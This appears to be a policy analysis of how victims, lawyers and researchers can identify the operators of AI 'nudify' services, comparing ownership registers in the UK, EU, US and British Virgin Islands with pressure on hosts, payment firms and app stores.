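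The UK government's *Value of Corporate Transparency in Tackling Crime* (2024) estimates how much the register is worth to people who use it against crime. About 1,000 representatives of businesses that must check their customers for money laundering said how much they would be willing to pay. The average was £4,400 a year per organisation, of which 80–90% was for details of directors and controllers.

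The study also measured how much longer police and other officials would be willing to wait for the information, and converted that time into salary costs. This put the value at £2,600 a year per user, though only 70 people took part and most were heavy users. About 80% of that value came from information that Companies House holds but does not publish, and which a victim's lawyer therefore cannot see. This supports collecting detailed information but is a weak argument for publishing it.

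### What the reading has led to

Groups that favour transparency reported most of the known successes, and they have little reason to collect failures. The table lists six cases described by U4 or Open Ownership, with each case's outcome and the kind of register access it required.

| Case | Who used the ownership data | Outcome | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eel smuggling, Britain | National Crime Agency | A conviction. The register showed that the trafficker owned 80% of a company linked to the shipment | Authorities only |
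| Mining licences, Nigeria | The licensing office | Over 15,000 applications rejected in 2019–21, after the office began to require ownership declarations | Authorities only |
| Mining licence, Ghana | A civil society group | The ministry revoked the licence | Campaigners |
| Agrofert, Slovakia | Transparency International Slovakia | An EU audit found a conflict of interest, and the European Commission suspended payments | Campaigners |
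| OpenLux, Luxembourg | Journalists | Reports on dozens of foreigners with alleged links to crime or corruption | Journalists, with the data in bulk |
| Beirut port explosion | Two financial crime investigators | A link between the ship that carried the explosive cargo and a British company | Probably public |

The Agrofert case is the clearest example of what an outsider can do with a register. Transparency International found that the Slovak register listed Andrej Babiš, then the Czech prime minister, as a beneficial owner of Agrofert, although he had moved his shares into trusts. Agrofert replied that Transparency International had misread the law and that Babiš did not control its Slovak companies. The EU's auditors concluded that he controlled the group through the trusts.

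U4 doesn't say how many applications failed because of their ownership, so the Nigerian figure is less informative than it looks. The OpenLux and Beirut investigations produced names and connections, but neither account reports a penalty. Open Ownership also credits the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, with contributing to more than $7.3 billion in fines and seized assets. Its reporters combine public records with leaked documents, so it's impossible to tell how much of that total depended on registers.

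In all the cases except perhaps the Beirut investigation, the people who used the registers were authorities, journalists or campaigners. These cases support access beyond the police, but a system that reliably admitted journalists and campaigners could have produced nearly all the same results. The case for opening a register to everyone has to rest more on speed, bulk data and access for people who fit no approved category, such as a victim's lawyer.

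The better-measured results concern other uses of ownership data. In 2015 Ecuador added a 3% levy on firms owned by entities in tax havens. Research presented in the Open Ownership symposium report suggests that the number of such firms then fell by about 30%, while domestic corporation tax receipts rose by about 17%. The tax authority could have applied that levy with a closed register. Open Ownership acknowledges "still limited systematic evidence" of real-world impact in *From reform to results* (2026). None of these cases or studies concerns an AI service.

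### A lawyer's first day

Suppose a victim's lawyer finds a company's name in the footer of a nudify site and looks it up the same morning.

If the company is British, she can read the public entry for each controller it has reported. The register also shows the company's directors, registered office and past filings, so she can check who was listed on the day someone made the fake image. By the evening she may have found a controller's social media accounts, as Bellingcat did with the owner of Itai Tech. She can write to that person, name them in a complaint if the evidence supports it, and work out which country's rules apply to serving them with legal papers.

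She still won't know whether the company runs the site, because the footer may be false, as BS Europe's owner says ClothOff's footer was. But she will have a real person to contact, who can deny involvement or point to someone else.

Some registers that governments call public would be less helpful than this. U4 found that Croatia's register accepted only users with an electronic identity from a handful of EU countries, and that Portugal's required a digital key available only to people with a Portuguese tax number. In a table published before the EU court's ruling, Lakhani lists 11 of the 27 member states as offering free access, and 5 as allowing searches by owner as well as by company. Without a search by owner, the lawyer can't easily find the other companies that belong to the same person.

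If a register requires users to show a legitimate interest, a lawyer acting for one client over a fake image will probably spend her first day on an application. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* describes a test of such access in 14 EU countries, many of which left requests pending for weeks. Paperwork, fees and language barriers were also common. New EU rules presume a legitimate interest for journalists, civil society groups and academics whose work relates to money laundering or the crimes behind it. The lawyer doesn't obviously belong to any of these groups. While she waits, the site can change the company named in its footer, as DrawNudes did during Bellingcat's investigation.

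If only authorities can use the register, she has to persuade the police to search it or ask a court to order disclosure. She may still learn something the same day, because many countries publish a company's directors or shareholders even when they keep its beneficial owners secret. The director of a one-person shell company is often also its owner, and a public ownership register would add little in that case. It would add most where a nominee director stands in for an owner who has reported their real name. But someone who pays for a nominee has an obvious reason to lie on the ownership form too.

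## The case for limiting who may see ownership data

Nearly everyone on an ownership register runs an ordinary business, and a public register exposes them as much as the few who run abusive services. Opponents of open access argue that this exposure can endanger honest owners, and that anyone with a good reason to look can apply for permission. The United States has gone further and no longer requires domestic companies to report their owners, on the grounds that reporting burdens small firms.

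### How publication can harm honest owners

Bellingcat used the details in Britain's register to find the owner of Itai Tech on social media. A stalker or a fraudster can do the same with anyone else on the register. Some of the people at risk are also targets of nudify services. For example, a woman who sells videos under a stage name may run her business through a company. If the register is public, anyone who knows the company's name can find her legal name.

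Supporters of open registers usually reply that the registrar can hide the entries of people in danger, as Britain does. That helps owners who know about a threat and can prove it, but it is less help to owners who learn of the danger after publication, because others may already have copied the entry.

A public register can also lead readers to blame the wrong person. If BS Europe's owner is right that ClothOff used his company's name without permission, anyone who looked up the company would have found an innocent man. Under restricted access, fewer people can make this mistake, but journalists often still have access, and their mistakes reach the most readers. Restriction therefore protects owners better from private snooping than from false accusations in the press.

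### The ruling in WM and Sovim

The most important ruling in favour of privacy came on 22 November 2022, when the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided WM and Sovim v Luxembourg Business Registers. It concerned a 2019 Luxembourg law that let anyone look up a company's owner online. The CJEU's *Arret de la grande chambre* (2022), the French text of the judgment, lists what the public could see: an owner's name, nationality, country of residence, full date and place of birth, and the kind and size of their stake. Only addresses and identity numbers stayed hidden. In exceptional circumstances, a company or its owner could ask the registrar to restrict access, and the registrar had to hide the entry while considering the request.

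A property company asked the registrar to hide the details of WM, its beneficial owner. The registrar refused, and WM went to court, arguing that frequent business trips to unstable countries with high crime created a serious risk of kidnapping, violence and death. The registrar answered that WM had shown neither exceptional circumstances nor any of the risks listed in the law. Sovim, a company which also wanted its owner's details hidden, challenged the law itself. It argued that nobody had shown how unchecked public searches would help to expose money launderers. A Luxembourg court referred both disputes to the CJEU.

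The judges held that publishing an owner's details interferes with the rights to respect for private life (Article 7) and protection of personal data (Article 8) in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, even if the details concern only business and nobody has suffered as a result. They found the interference serious because readers can build a picture of someone's wealth and investments. An unlimited number of people can look at the data, including for reasons unrelated to fighting crime, and once they have copied it, the owner can do little to prevent misuse.

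A serious interference can still be lawful if it serves an important aim and goes no further than necessary. The CJEU accepted that preventing money laundering is such an aim and that public access contributes to it. It did not accept transparency as sufficient on its own, because the EU's transparency principle mainly concerns public bodies and public money, and the data concerned private owners.

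The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that public access to ownership data was not necessary. Under the EU's earlier rule, from 2015, outsiders had to show a legitimate interest. The European Commission and the Council, which represents member governments, said the EU dropped this rule because the lack of a common definition of legitimate interest caused practical difficulties. The court found that this difficulty "is no reason" to give the general public access, according to its press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022). It also found that public access was considerably more intrusive than the old rule, without enough added benefit to justify it. The directive allowed countries to hide the entries of people at risk, but the court held that this was not a sufficient safeguard.

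The court's view of the benefits fits the known successes of open registers, nearly all of which came from officials, journalists or campaigners. But its comparison assumes that registers would admit such people without much delay. Transparency International met delays when it tested such access, which gives reason to doubt that assumption. The ruling is also poor evidence of how often publication leads to kidnapping or fraud, because the court did not need to find that anyone had come to harm and left WM's own dispute to the Luxembourg judges.

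Austria and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public after the ruling. Luxembourg was about to restrict its register too, according to the eucrim legal news report *No Unrestricted Access to Data of Beneficial Owners*. Journalists had used that register for the OpenLux investigation, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Public Beneficial Ownership* cites as an example of why public access matters. The ruling struck down the EU-wide duty to open registers to the public but did not order countries to close them. Latvia's ownership data were still public in February 2026, according to Transparency International EU.

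### How legitimate-interest access works in the EU

The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) restored the legitimate-interest test and supplied much of the missing definition. Applicants must have an interest in preventing or combating money laundering, terrorist financing or a "predicate offence", a crime that produces the money to be laundered. Those who qualify can see the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake, but not their address, so a claimant would still have to find out where to send legal papers.

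The journalists, civil society groups and academics who the directive presumes qualify for access do not need previous experience in the field or a link to the company they are researching. They can also see past owners, a description of the ownership structure and the records of companies dissolved in the previous five years. This information would help trace who runs a service like ClothOff, which has named several companies over time.

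The presumption also covers some businesses and officials, including anyone likely to do business with a company who wants to avoid a link to money laundering. Everyone else has to apply case by case, and the register's operator considers their occupation and connection to the company.

Since 10 November 2026, registers have had to answer within 12 working days, according to Transparency International EU. The directive lets a register extend this deadline by 12 working days, twice, after a sudden rush of applications, and by 7 more if it asks for further documents. An applicant could therefore wait up to 43 working days, or nearly nine weeks. Successful applicants receive a certificate that lasts three years, and the register must answer their later requests within 7 working days.

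Registers can charge a fee, but only to cover their costs. They must give reasons for refusing a request, and the applicant can challenge the refusal. It is too early to know how well registers will keep to the 12-day limit. Countries must record what share of requests they refuse in each category, but the European Commission's first report on these statistics is not due until 2030.

The new directive also requires countries to offer exemptions to people at risk, whereas the 2015 directive only allowed them to. Fewer people could therefore see the data of an owner in WM's position, and the owner could apply to hide some or all personal details from them too. The registrar must examine each request in detail, and countries must publish yearly figures on how many exemptions they grant and why. Those figures should show whether exemptions remain rare.

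### The United States exempts its own companies

The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 created a register for the authorities, not the public, so the main argument against it has been the cost of complying. From 1 January 2024, many corporations, limited liability companies and similar businesses, both American and foreign, had to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury (Weber and Issar, 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*).

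BDO's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Relieves U.S. Companies of Beneficial Ownership Reporting Obligations* describes how a series of lawsuits disrupted enforcement. FinCEN temporarily suspended its ownership reporting requirements, and on 26 March 2025 it issued an interim rule that exempted companies formed in the United States.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on 11 August 2026 that the exemption would become permanent. The final rule took effect three days later. The Treasury relied on a power the act gives it to exempt companies in certain circumstances, according to Thomson Reuters' *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already reported.

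The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke estimates that the old rules placed duties on millions of small and mid-sized businesses. Most of them presumably have nothing to hide, so even a short form creates a lot of work in total for little useful information. But a firm with a single owner can easily name that person. It is also hard to spare small firms without sparing shell companies, because a shell company with no staff looks like a very small firm on paper. The exemption covers every company formed in the United States, regardless of size, so it is much broader than it needs to be to spare small businesses.

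According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction may still have to report their owners to FinCEN, and even they can leave out American owners. Someone in Spain who forms a new company in Delaware therefore does not have to report, but someone who registers an existing Spanish company there generally does. Two companies in the ClothOff investigation, Aurora Borealis in Delaware and Sol Ecom in Florida, are American and so exempt.

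The exemption has no end date, but the act is still law. In *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, the law firm Butler Snow does not think the final rule necessarily settles the matter for domestic companies. If a court or a later administration restored the reporting duty, FinCEN would have to collect much of the deleted information again.

### Applying for access in the British Virgin Islands

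The New Jersey plaintiff in the ClothOff case alleges that a company registered in the British Virgin Islands is behind the service, so the territory's access rules matter to the case. The Government of the Virgin Islands' *Legitimate interest access now fully operational* announces that journalists, academics and civil society groups can apply to see ownership information through an online platform. It says this approach is consistent with that of other British overseas territories, and cites the CJEU's ruling as one reason for the international move towards restricted access.

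The BVI system opened on 1 April 2026. Appleby's *Navigating the New Legitimate Interest Access Regime for BVI Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026) sets out the test. Applicants must be investigating, preventing or detecting money laundering, terrorist financing or proliferation financing, which pays for the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Otherwise, they must be checking a client or meeting other duties under the territory's own money-laundering laws. Unlike the EU's test, Appleby's summary does not mention the crimes that produce the money. A researcher who wants to know who sells fake nude images may therefore need to show an interest in where the payments go.

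Company owners in the British Virgin Islands can also ask for an exemption on wider grounds than in the EU. Maples Group's *BVI Beneficial Ownership Information* lists safety concerns, sensitive commercial interests and ongoing legal disputes. The EU directive covers only owners who are minors, legally incapable or at disproportionate risk of crimes such as fraud, violence or harassment. An exemption for legal disputes could protect a company from an opponent who wants the data only to pressure it. It could also give an operator grounds to ask for secrecy when a victim sues, though the registrar would not have to agree.

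Transparency International UK's *Providing legitimate interest access*, a response to the territory's earlier consultation, calls the proposal "woefully inadequate". The group argued that the proposal fell short of the EU's standards and that its application process was too complex and exposed investigators to reprisals. The final rules may have addressed some of these criticisms of the draft, but the narrow purpose test and broad exemptions still make access less certain than under the EU directive.

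### Is a nudify service a money-laundering matter?

In both the EU and the British Virgin Islands, whether a victim can see ownership data depends partly on whether the service has any connection to money laundering. In EU law, that connection is easier to establish than it sounds, because the crime that produced the money need not be financial.

The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2025), which concerns two requests for ownership data in Liechtenstein, quotes the definition in the EU's 2015 directive. That definition covers "any kind of criminal involvement" in a list of crimes such as corruption, and in any other offence with a maximum prison sentence of more than one year. Countries that set minimum sentences can instead include offences with a minimum of more than six months. The European Parliament and Council's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons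 with legitimate interest* (2024) notes that the new directive takes its definition of money laundering from a 2018 EU criminal-law directive. The 2018 directive uses the same thresholds.

Small differences between national laws could therefore decide an application. Sharing a sexual deepfake is serious enough to count in a country where the maximum sentence is two years in prison, but not where it is exactly one year. Sexual images of children usually carry much longer sentences, so a service that makes them is more likely to qualify.

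The applicant also has to connect the crime to the operator. A classmate who shares a fake nude may commit an offence without earning anything from it. The operator earns money from the image, but may argue that only the user broke the law. The applicant's case is stronger where the law makes it a crime to provide the tool, or treats the operator as an accomplice. Evidence of hidden payments would also help, such as ClothOff's practice of disguising sales as video-game purchases.

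### Would a victim, her lawyer or a researcher qualify?

The answers in the table are an interpretation of the rules, because these legal texts contain no published decision on such an application. They assume the company is on a register in the EU or the British Virgin Islands.

| Applicant | EU | British Virgin Islands |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Possible, case by case | Unlikely, unless she is investigating money laundering |
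| Victim's lawyer | Possible, case by case | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Researcher studying abusive AI services | Likely, if the research concerns serious enough crimes | Possible, if the research concerns money laundering |
| Journalist investigating the operator's profits | Yes, in most cases | Likely |
| Payment firm checking a possible customer | Yes | Yes, if the territory's own law requires the check |

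The victim has an obvious connection to the company that runs the site, which helps under the EU's case-by-case test, but proving the right purpose is harder. If she wants the operator's name to claim damages, a registrar could decide that she is seeking compensation, not trying to prevent crime. She could reply that suing the operator helps to stop a criminal business. The directive does not specify which view is correct.

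Her lawyer faces the same question about purpose. Lawyers in the EU can use the registers for some checks on their own clients, but here the lawyer would be checking an opponent. Under an older EU directive from 2018, as quoted by the EFTA Court, countries should not limit legitimate interest to pending legal proceedings. This gives her some support, because it implies that someone with a pending case could qualify, and perhaps someone still preparing one. But the wording comes from a passage mainly about trusts, so a register might give it little weight.

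A lawyer outside the EU, such as one acting for the New Jersey plaintiff, must also satisfy EU rules on sending personal data abroad. Those rules make an exception for registers open to people with a legitimate interest, so they are probably a smaller obstacle than proving the right purpose.

A researcher's chance of seeing ownership data depends on how the project relates to crime. Someone tracing who profits from illegal sexual images has a good claim to the presumption for academics, but someone comparing the quality of image generators does not, even if the study includes nudify services.

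Victims and lawyers who get access also risk being identified to the owner. The directive forbids registers from alerting a company when someone looks it up, but requires them to record every reader. An owner can use data protection law to ask who has seen their details. The register must then protect the identities of journalists and civil society groups, and tell the owner only their occupation. The directive gives no such automatic protection to a victim or her lawyer. A victim could argue under general data protection law that revealing her name would endanger her, but it may be safer to ask a journalist or campaign group to apply for access instead.

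A web host considering a nudify service as a customer may be able to see the owner's name more easily than any of them. The directive's presumption for likely business partners would probably cover the host, giving it a clearer right to the name than the woman in the fake image has.

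## The case for acting through hosts, payment firms and app stores

A web host can stop serving a nudify site without knowing who owns it. Some officials and researchers therefore want to spend less effort finding owners and more acting through the firms that abusive services need to run. These include hosts, payment processors, app stores, sign-in providers and domain registrars, which rent out web addresses. Most are well-known companies that can be found without searching a register, and they have lawyers, assets and a reputation to protect.

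David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, began by suing the operators of nudify sites. By February 2026, when he spoke to Mantzarlis, he wanted others to act too, and in July he turned to Apple and Google. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) make the fullest academic case in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. They argue that prosecuting individuals, which they don't oppose, can't prevent abuse at scale because another app soon replaces each one that closes.

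Researchers have sorted the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images into 11 categories, from training datasets to payment processors, and checked which of them American laws cover. Only 5 of 63 state laws explicitly address technology companies. The researchers read two of these as covering the websites and social platforms where images spread, and three as covering the tools that make them. None is aimed at hosts, registrars, payment firms or app stores, so state lawmakers have hardly tried acting through these companies.

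### What nudify sites rent from others

*AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025), an audit published by Indicator, gives the first estimate of what nudify websites earn and lists their suppliers. Mantzarlis and the researcher Santiago Lakatos reviewed 85 sites by hand, inspecting their source code for traces of outside suppliers and collecting further data from third-party platforms. They found that 62 sites used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Some took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech.

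The audit estimates the sites' combined revenue at up to $36 million a year. Ding and colleagues cite this as "over $36 million", but $36 million is the top of the estimate. That averages about $420,000 per site, though the busiest sites probably take most of the revenue. Few businesses of that size could build their own data centre or card network.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found a similar pattern in its larger survey a year later.

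| Supplier | Mantzarlis, 85 sites (2025) | Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 181 sites (2026) | What a site loses if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host or delivery network | Amazon or Cloudflare: 62 | Cloudflare: 104; Vercel: 28 | Speed and protection from attack, or the whole site until it moves |
| Domain registrar | Not reported | Namecheap: 65 | Possibly its address, and the visitors who know it |
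| Sign-in provider | Google: 53 | Not reported | An easy way for users to log in |
| Payment firm | Several, no count | Names or logos of Square: 39; Stripe: 25; PayPal: 20 | Customers who won't pay any other way |

A supplier's presence on a site doesn't show how much the site depends on it. Cloudflare's delivery network, for example, keeps copies of a site's pages on servers around the world and stands between visitors and the site's real host. Without it the site could keep running, but it would load more slowly, be easier to attack and reveal who hosts it. The payment figures are even weaker evidence, because a site can display a payment firm's logo without having an account with that firm. The institute looked closely at 28 of the sites and found that card payments often went through cryptocurrency firms.

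Losing a web address probably does these sites more damage than losing advertising. About 52% of visits to the ten busiest sites were direct, for instance from people who typed the address or used a bookmark. Another 25% came from search engines, and only about 6% came from social media and display advertising combined. A ban on advertising would therefore leave most visits unaffected, although some regular visitors may have first found the sites through advertising.

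### How many suppliers have to refuse

Tracing and penalizing an owner takes several steps, and the effort fails if any one of them does. Cutting off suppliers can succeed through one kind of supplier alone, because an operator who can't find a host is out of business even if every payment firm is willing to help. But this works only if every host refuses.

Suppose a site could use any of *n* suppliers, and each would refuse it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is *pⁿ*. If each supplier is 90% likely to refuse, 20 hosts would all refuse the site only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), while two app stores would both refuse it 81% of the time (0.9² = 0.81).

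These numbers are invented, and real refusals are not independent, because firms copy each other and respond to the same bad publicity. But the calculation suggests that pressure would be most effective on card networks and app stores, because there are only a few major card networks and two main app stores, while hosts and registrars are plentiful. Ding and colleagues report that 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay in 2025. The attorneys general asked the firms to refuse sellers of deepfake tools and to look for such sellers in their own networks without waiting for complaints.

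### What happened when suppliers withdrew

MrDeepFakes was the best-known site for sharing deepfake pornography and had more than 650,000 users. It closed on 6 May 2025 with a notice that a "critical service provider terminated service permanently" and that it had lost too much data to continue. Ding and colleagues cite the closure as evidence that such sites depend on their suppliers. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) still describes the site as defunct more than a year later.

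The provider that stopped serving MrDeepFakes and its reason for leaving remain unknown, so it is hard to tell whether anyone could repeat the shutdown. The site might have survived if it had kept a backup. It had also grown out of an earlier ban, as many members of Reddit's main deepfake forum moved there when Reddit closed the forum in 2018.

Closing MrDeepFakes removed a place to share images, but people could still make them. According to later figures from Indicator, ten of the leading nudify sites had more than 10 million combined visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. ClothOff's main address had 1.98 million visits that month, more than twice its monthly average from the previous December to May. Five of the ten sites still used Cloudflare, and six still accepted Google sign-ins.

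The traffic figures are poor evidence that withdrawal fails, because two of the largest suppliers hadn't fully withdrawn. They do suggest that publicity alone achieves little, since Indicator had published its findings about Cloudflare and Google three months earlier.

Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, offers a better test. In 2025 it banned models that reproduce real people's likenesses. Ding and colleagues note that users then copied more than 5,000 models to a rival, Hugging Face, but Medeiros and colleagues treat the ban as proof that hosts can act effectively. Both could be right, because researchers had counted almost 35,000 models of this kind, most of them sexual. If the two counts are comparable, users copied about one in seven.

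### Repeated removals from the app stores

Apple and Google both ban nudify apps, but outsiders repeatedly found such apps in their stores during 2026. If suppliers have more power when there are few of them, these two companies should be well placed to stop the apps.

The Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of an American watchdog group, was responsible for the first two rounds. Its *Broken Promises* appeared in January, and *Dangerous by Design*, which examined the stores' search functions, followed in April.

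| Month in 2026 | Who raised the problem | What they found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project | 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on the App Store | Each company removed more than two dozen |
| April | Tech Transparency Project | More apps, some of which the stores' own search led to | Apple removed 15 and Google 7 |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney | 5 apps on Google Play and 8 on the App Store | A demand to remove them within 28 days |
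| November | AI Forensics, a research group, and the magazine WIRED | 444 linked app records, with 27 apps on Google Play and 21 on the App Store in September | Apple removed 19; Google had already removed most |

The apps in the January report had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, according to Ding and colleagues. These totals aren't comparable with Indicator's $36 million for websites, because they cover everything the apps do. Many people presumably downloaded the apps for harmless uses, such as putting a friend's face on a film star.

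The stores' efforts had some effect. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps in both stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer brought them up.

Some campaigners doubt that the companies will do enough voluntarily. In May, a coalition of 55 organisations asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). The San Francisco letters followed in mid-July. TechSpot reports that Chiu accuses both companies of "aiding and abetting" illegal sales of deepfake pornography, because their stores carry the apps, handle customers' in-app payments and take a cut of the money.

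Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026) stresses that Chiu's argument is about payment systems, not content moderation. Chiu probably has a legal reason for focusing on payments. Section 230, a US law, protects online platforms from many claims over material that other people supply, but processing a sale and taking a commission are the store's own acts. No court has yet endorsed the argument in this dispute. A cease-and-desist letter is only a demand, although some headlines said the companies were "ordered" to act.

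### Apps that change after review

The November case shows how a service can get past a store's checks. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that the apps looked like tools for language lessons, workouts or pet portraits. Once installed, an app contacted a server that controlled whether it showed the ordinary tool or a hidden deepfake generator. One apparent trigger for the generator was arriving through an explicit advertisement on a Meta platform. A reviewer who installed the app from its store page might therefore see only the ordinary tool.

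AI Forensics analysed one such app, which offered new hairstyles and outfits, and used the settings of related websites to find others. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that the researchers linked 444 app records to the network, though not all the apps were in the stores at the same time. They also found over 84,000 advertisements since January that fitted the network's pattern.

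Apple said that "these apps complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers had later replaced the web content the apps load. In October, before WIRED's report, Apple had changed its guidelines to explicitly forbid this. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the network's web domains and blocked 209 apps from advertising.

The disguise worked, but someone who searches a store for a nudify app is unlikely to install what looks like a pet portrait tool, so the network had to buy advertisements to bring in customers who knew what the app did. That made the network more dependent on Meta, which could stop the advertisements without waiting for either app store to act.

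WIRED traced the apps to developers in China and to KeLing Technology Limited, a Hong Kong company, but as with ClothOff, the company name was only a first step toward identifying who ran them. According to Gangwar, the company reportedly removed signs of its connection after WIRED made contact.

### What suppliers can find out about operators

A supplier can help identify the operator as well as withdraw its service. It has usually dealt with the operator or someone acting for them, so it may hold a name, an email address, login records or bank account details. Know-your-customer rules, which require a firm to establish who its client is, would make these records more reliable. Three sets of rules, two European and one proposed in the United States, show how far such duties could go.

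Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act has applied since February 2024 to online platforms where consumers can buy from traders, such as marketplaces and app stores. Small platforms are exempt. Before a trader can sell there, the platform must obtain their name, address, phone number and email address, a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent, payment account details and any company registration number. It must then make "best efforts" to check that the information is reliable, using free official databases or documents from the trader. It must suspend traders who don't correct false details.

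Customers can see the trader's contact details and registration number, but not the identity document or the bank account. The platform must keep the full file for six months after the trader leaves and then delete it, so the file may be gone if a victim learns about an image a year later.

The rule applies to a nudify app in a large app store or a seller on a marketplace such as G2A, but not to nudify sites that sell credits on their own pages, because those sites sell directly to customers rather than through a platform.

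Article 28 of the NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law from 2022, requires registrars and the bodies that run domain endings such as .eu to keep accurate records of who registers each domain. The records must include a name, email address and phone number, and registrars must have procedures for verifying them. They must publish details that are not personal data, which should generally include the name of a company that registers a domain. They must answer lawful and well-founded requests for the remaining details within 72 hours, much sooner than an EU ownership register has to answer a new applicant.

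The directive also covers registrars outside the EU that offer services there, which could include Namecheap. But it takes effect through national laws, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline to pass them. Most nudify domains still hid their owner's details when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed them in 2026. Their registrars may still be following the rules, since they may hold verified names that they can't publish.

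In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers. Providers would have to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and identify each customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership. The department was concerned about foreign hackers and foreign training of large AI models, not image abuse, but the rule would have covered a foreign nudify service that rented American servers.

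The department had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The revocation did not affect the other order, from 2021, which contains the original instruction to identify foreign customers.

Of the three, only the American proposal would expressly require identifying who is behind a company. A company's name can satisfy the two EU rules, but it may reveal little, as with the Delaware company that took payments for ClothOff on G2A. An investigator who gets only a company name from a supplier still needs an ownership register or another supplier that has asked who the owner is.

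Banks are the most promising of these intermediaries, because anti-money-laundering rules already require them to identify the beneficial owners of their corporate customers. The payment account number that a marketplace must collect could lead police to the bank, though sites that use cryptocurrency or disguised payments may have no such account.

Closing a service down can also make its operator harder to trace, because a host that closes an account and deletes its contents may destroy the records that identify the operator. Police or a claimant's lawyer would do better to have the records preserved before asking for the closure, even if that leaves the site running for a few more days.

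### Services that move elsewhere

Many nudify sites run on common software that an operator can quickly reinstall with another supplier. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue therefore expects that lasting disruption would need several suppliers to act together. Medeiros and colleagues studied more than 280,000 comments on 4chan and 78,000 Reddit submissions, and found that forum users also adapted when mainstream sites restricted them, passing on tools and instructions through temporary file-sharing services and private messaging apps.

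Removing an app from a store also won't stop customers who already know how to reach the service directly or through messaging apps. Many teenagers do, according to remarks by Chad Steel, a digital forensics researcher at George Mason University, in a Bloomberg article carried by the Daily Herald. Steel led a survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half of whom said they had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves or someone else.

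Advocates can reply that the harm can fall even if a service survives. A site that changes its address loses some of the visitors who come directly, and one that accepts only cryptocurrency loses customers who have none. People with the technical skills to run a free image model on their own computer need no supplier, but commercial nudify services exist for people without those skills, including many of the schoolchildren who use them on classmates. Extra inconvenience is more likely to deter these users than the regulars on 4chan. No study has yet measured the size of this effect, and Ding and colleagues list such ripple effects among the questions that need research.

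Disguise is harder to deal with, because a front company with a genuine registration and a harmless-looking app can pass an honest check. But many of the known failures involved no clever disguise. In September 2026 Indicator reported that Meta had run at least 11,000 ads for nudifiers that year. At least 5,909 of them promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. Meta could have stopped about half of the ads in that sample by checking new ones against those reports.

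A supplier may also deal with its customers through another supplier. Tech Transparency Project found in July that nudify advertisements had reached Meta through GatherOne, an agency that places ads for Chinese clients. GatherOne told Bloomberg that it has a zero-tolerance policy and was suspending new advertising accounts for AI nudifying and face-swap services, according to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026). It also permanently cut off the company linked to one app. Meta depended on the agency to know who its clients were, much as a bank may depend on a formation agent. In both cases, the intermediary earns more by accepting customers than by refusing them.

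### Lawful services and the right to be heard

GatherOne's suspension covers face-swap services in general, including any harmless ones. Indicator reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and found that 109 could produce deepfake nudes. Another 16 refused only some attempts. A store that removed every app capable of abuse would therefore remove most face-swapping apps, along with their many innocent uses.

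In the same study, 125 of the apps failed at least once, so the other 30 presumably refused every attempt. This suggests that face-swap apps can have working safeguards. It would be better for a store to give developers a deadline to add safeguards, then remove only the apps that still lack them. Apple appears to have used this kind of pressure on a much larger company, Elon Musk's xAI. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove xAI's chatbot, Grok, from the App Store over sexualised deepfakes.

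A more basic objection is that private firms would decide which businesses survive, with no judge and perhaps no explanation. Few people regret the closure of MrDeepFakes, but the public doesn't know who made the decision or why, and a provider could drop a lawful site in the same way. A payment firm has particular reason to be overcautious, because it loses very little by refusing one small customer and risks a scandal by keeping the wrong one.

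Legal duties would reduce this problem but not remove it. Under the Digital Services Act, a host that removes material or closes an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms generally has to give the customer reasons. Larger online platforms must also handle complaints about such decisions. Payment firms are not hosts, so these protections don't usually cover a site that loses its card processing. A law could instead require suppliers to act only after a court or regulator has found a service illegal. Operators would then get a hearing, but also more time to move.

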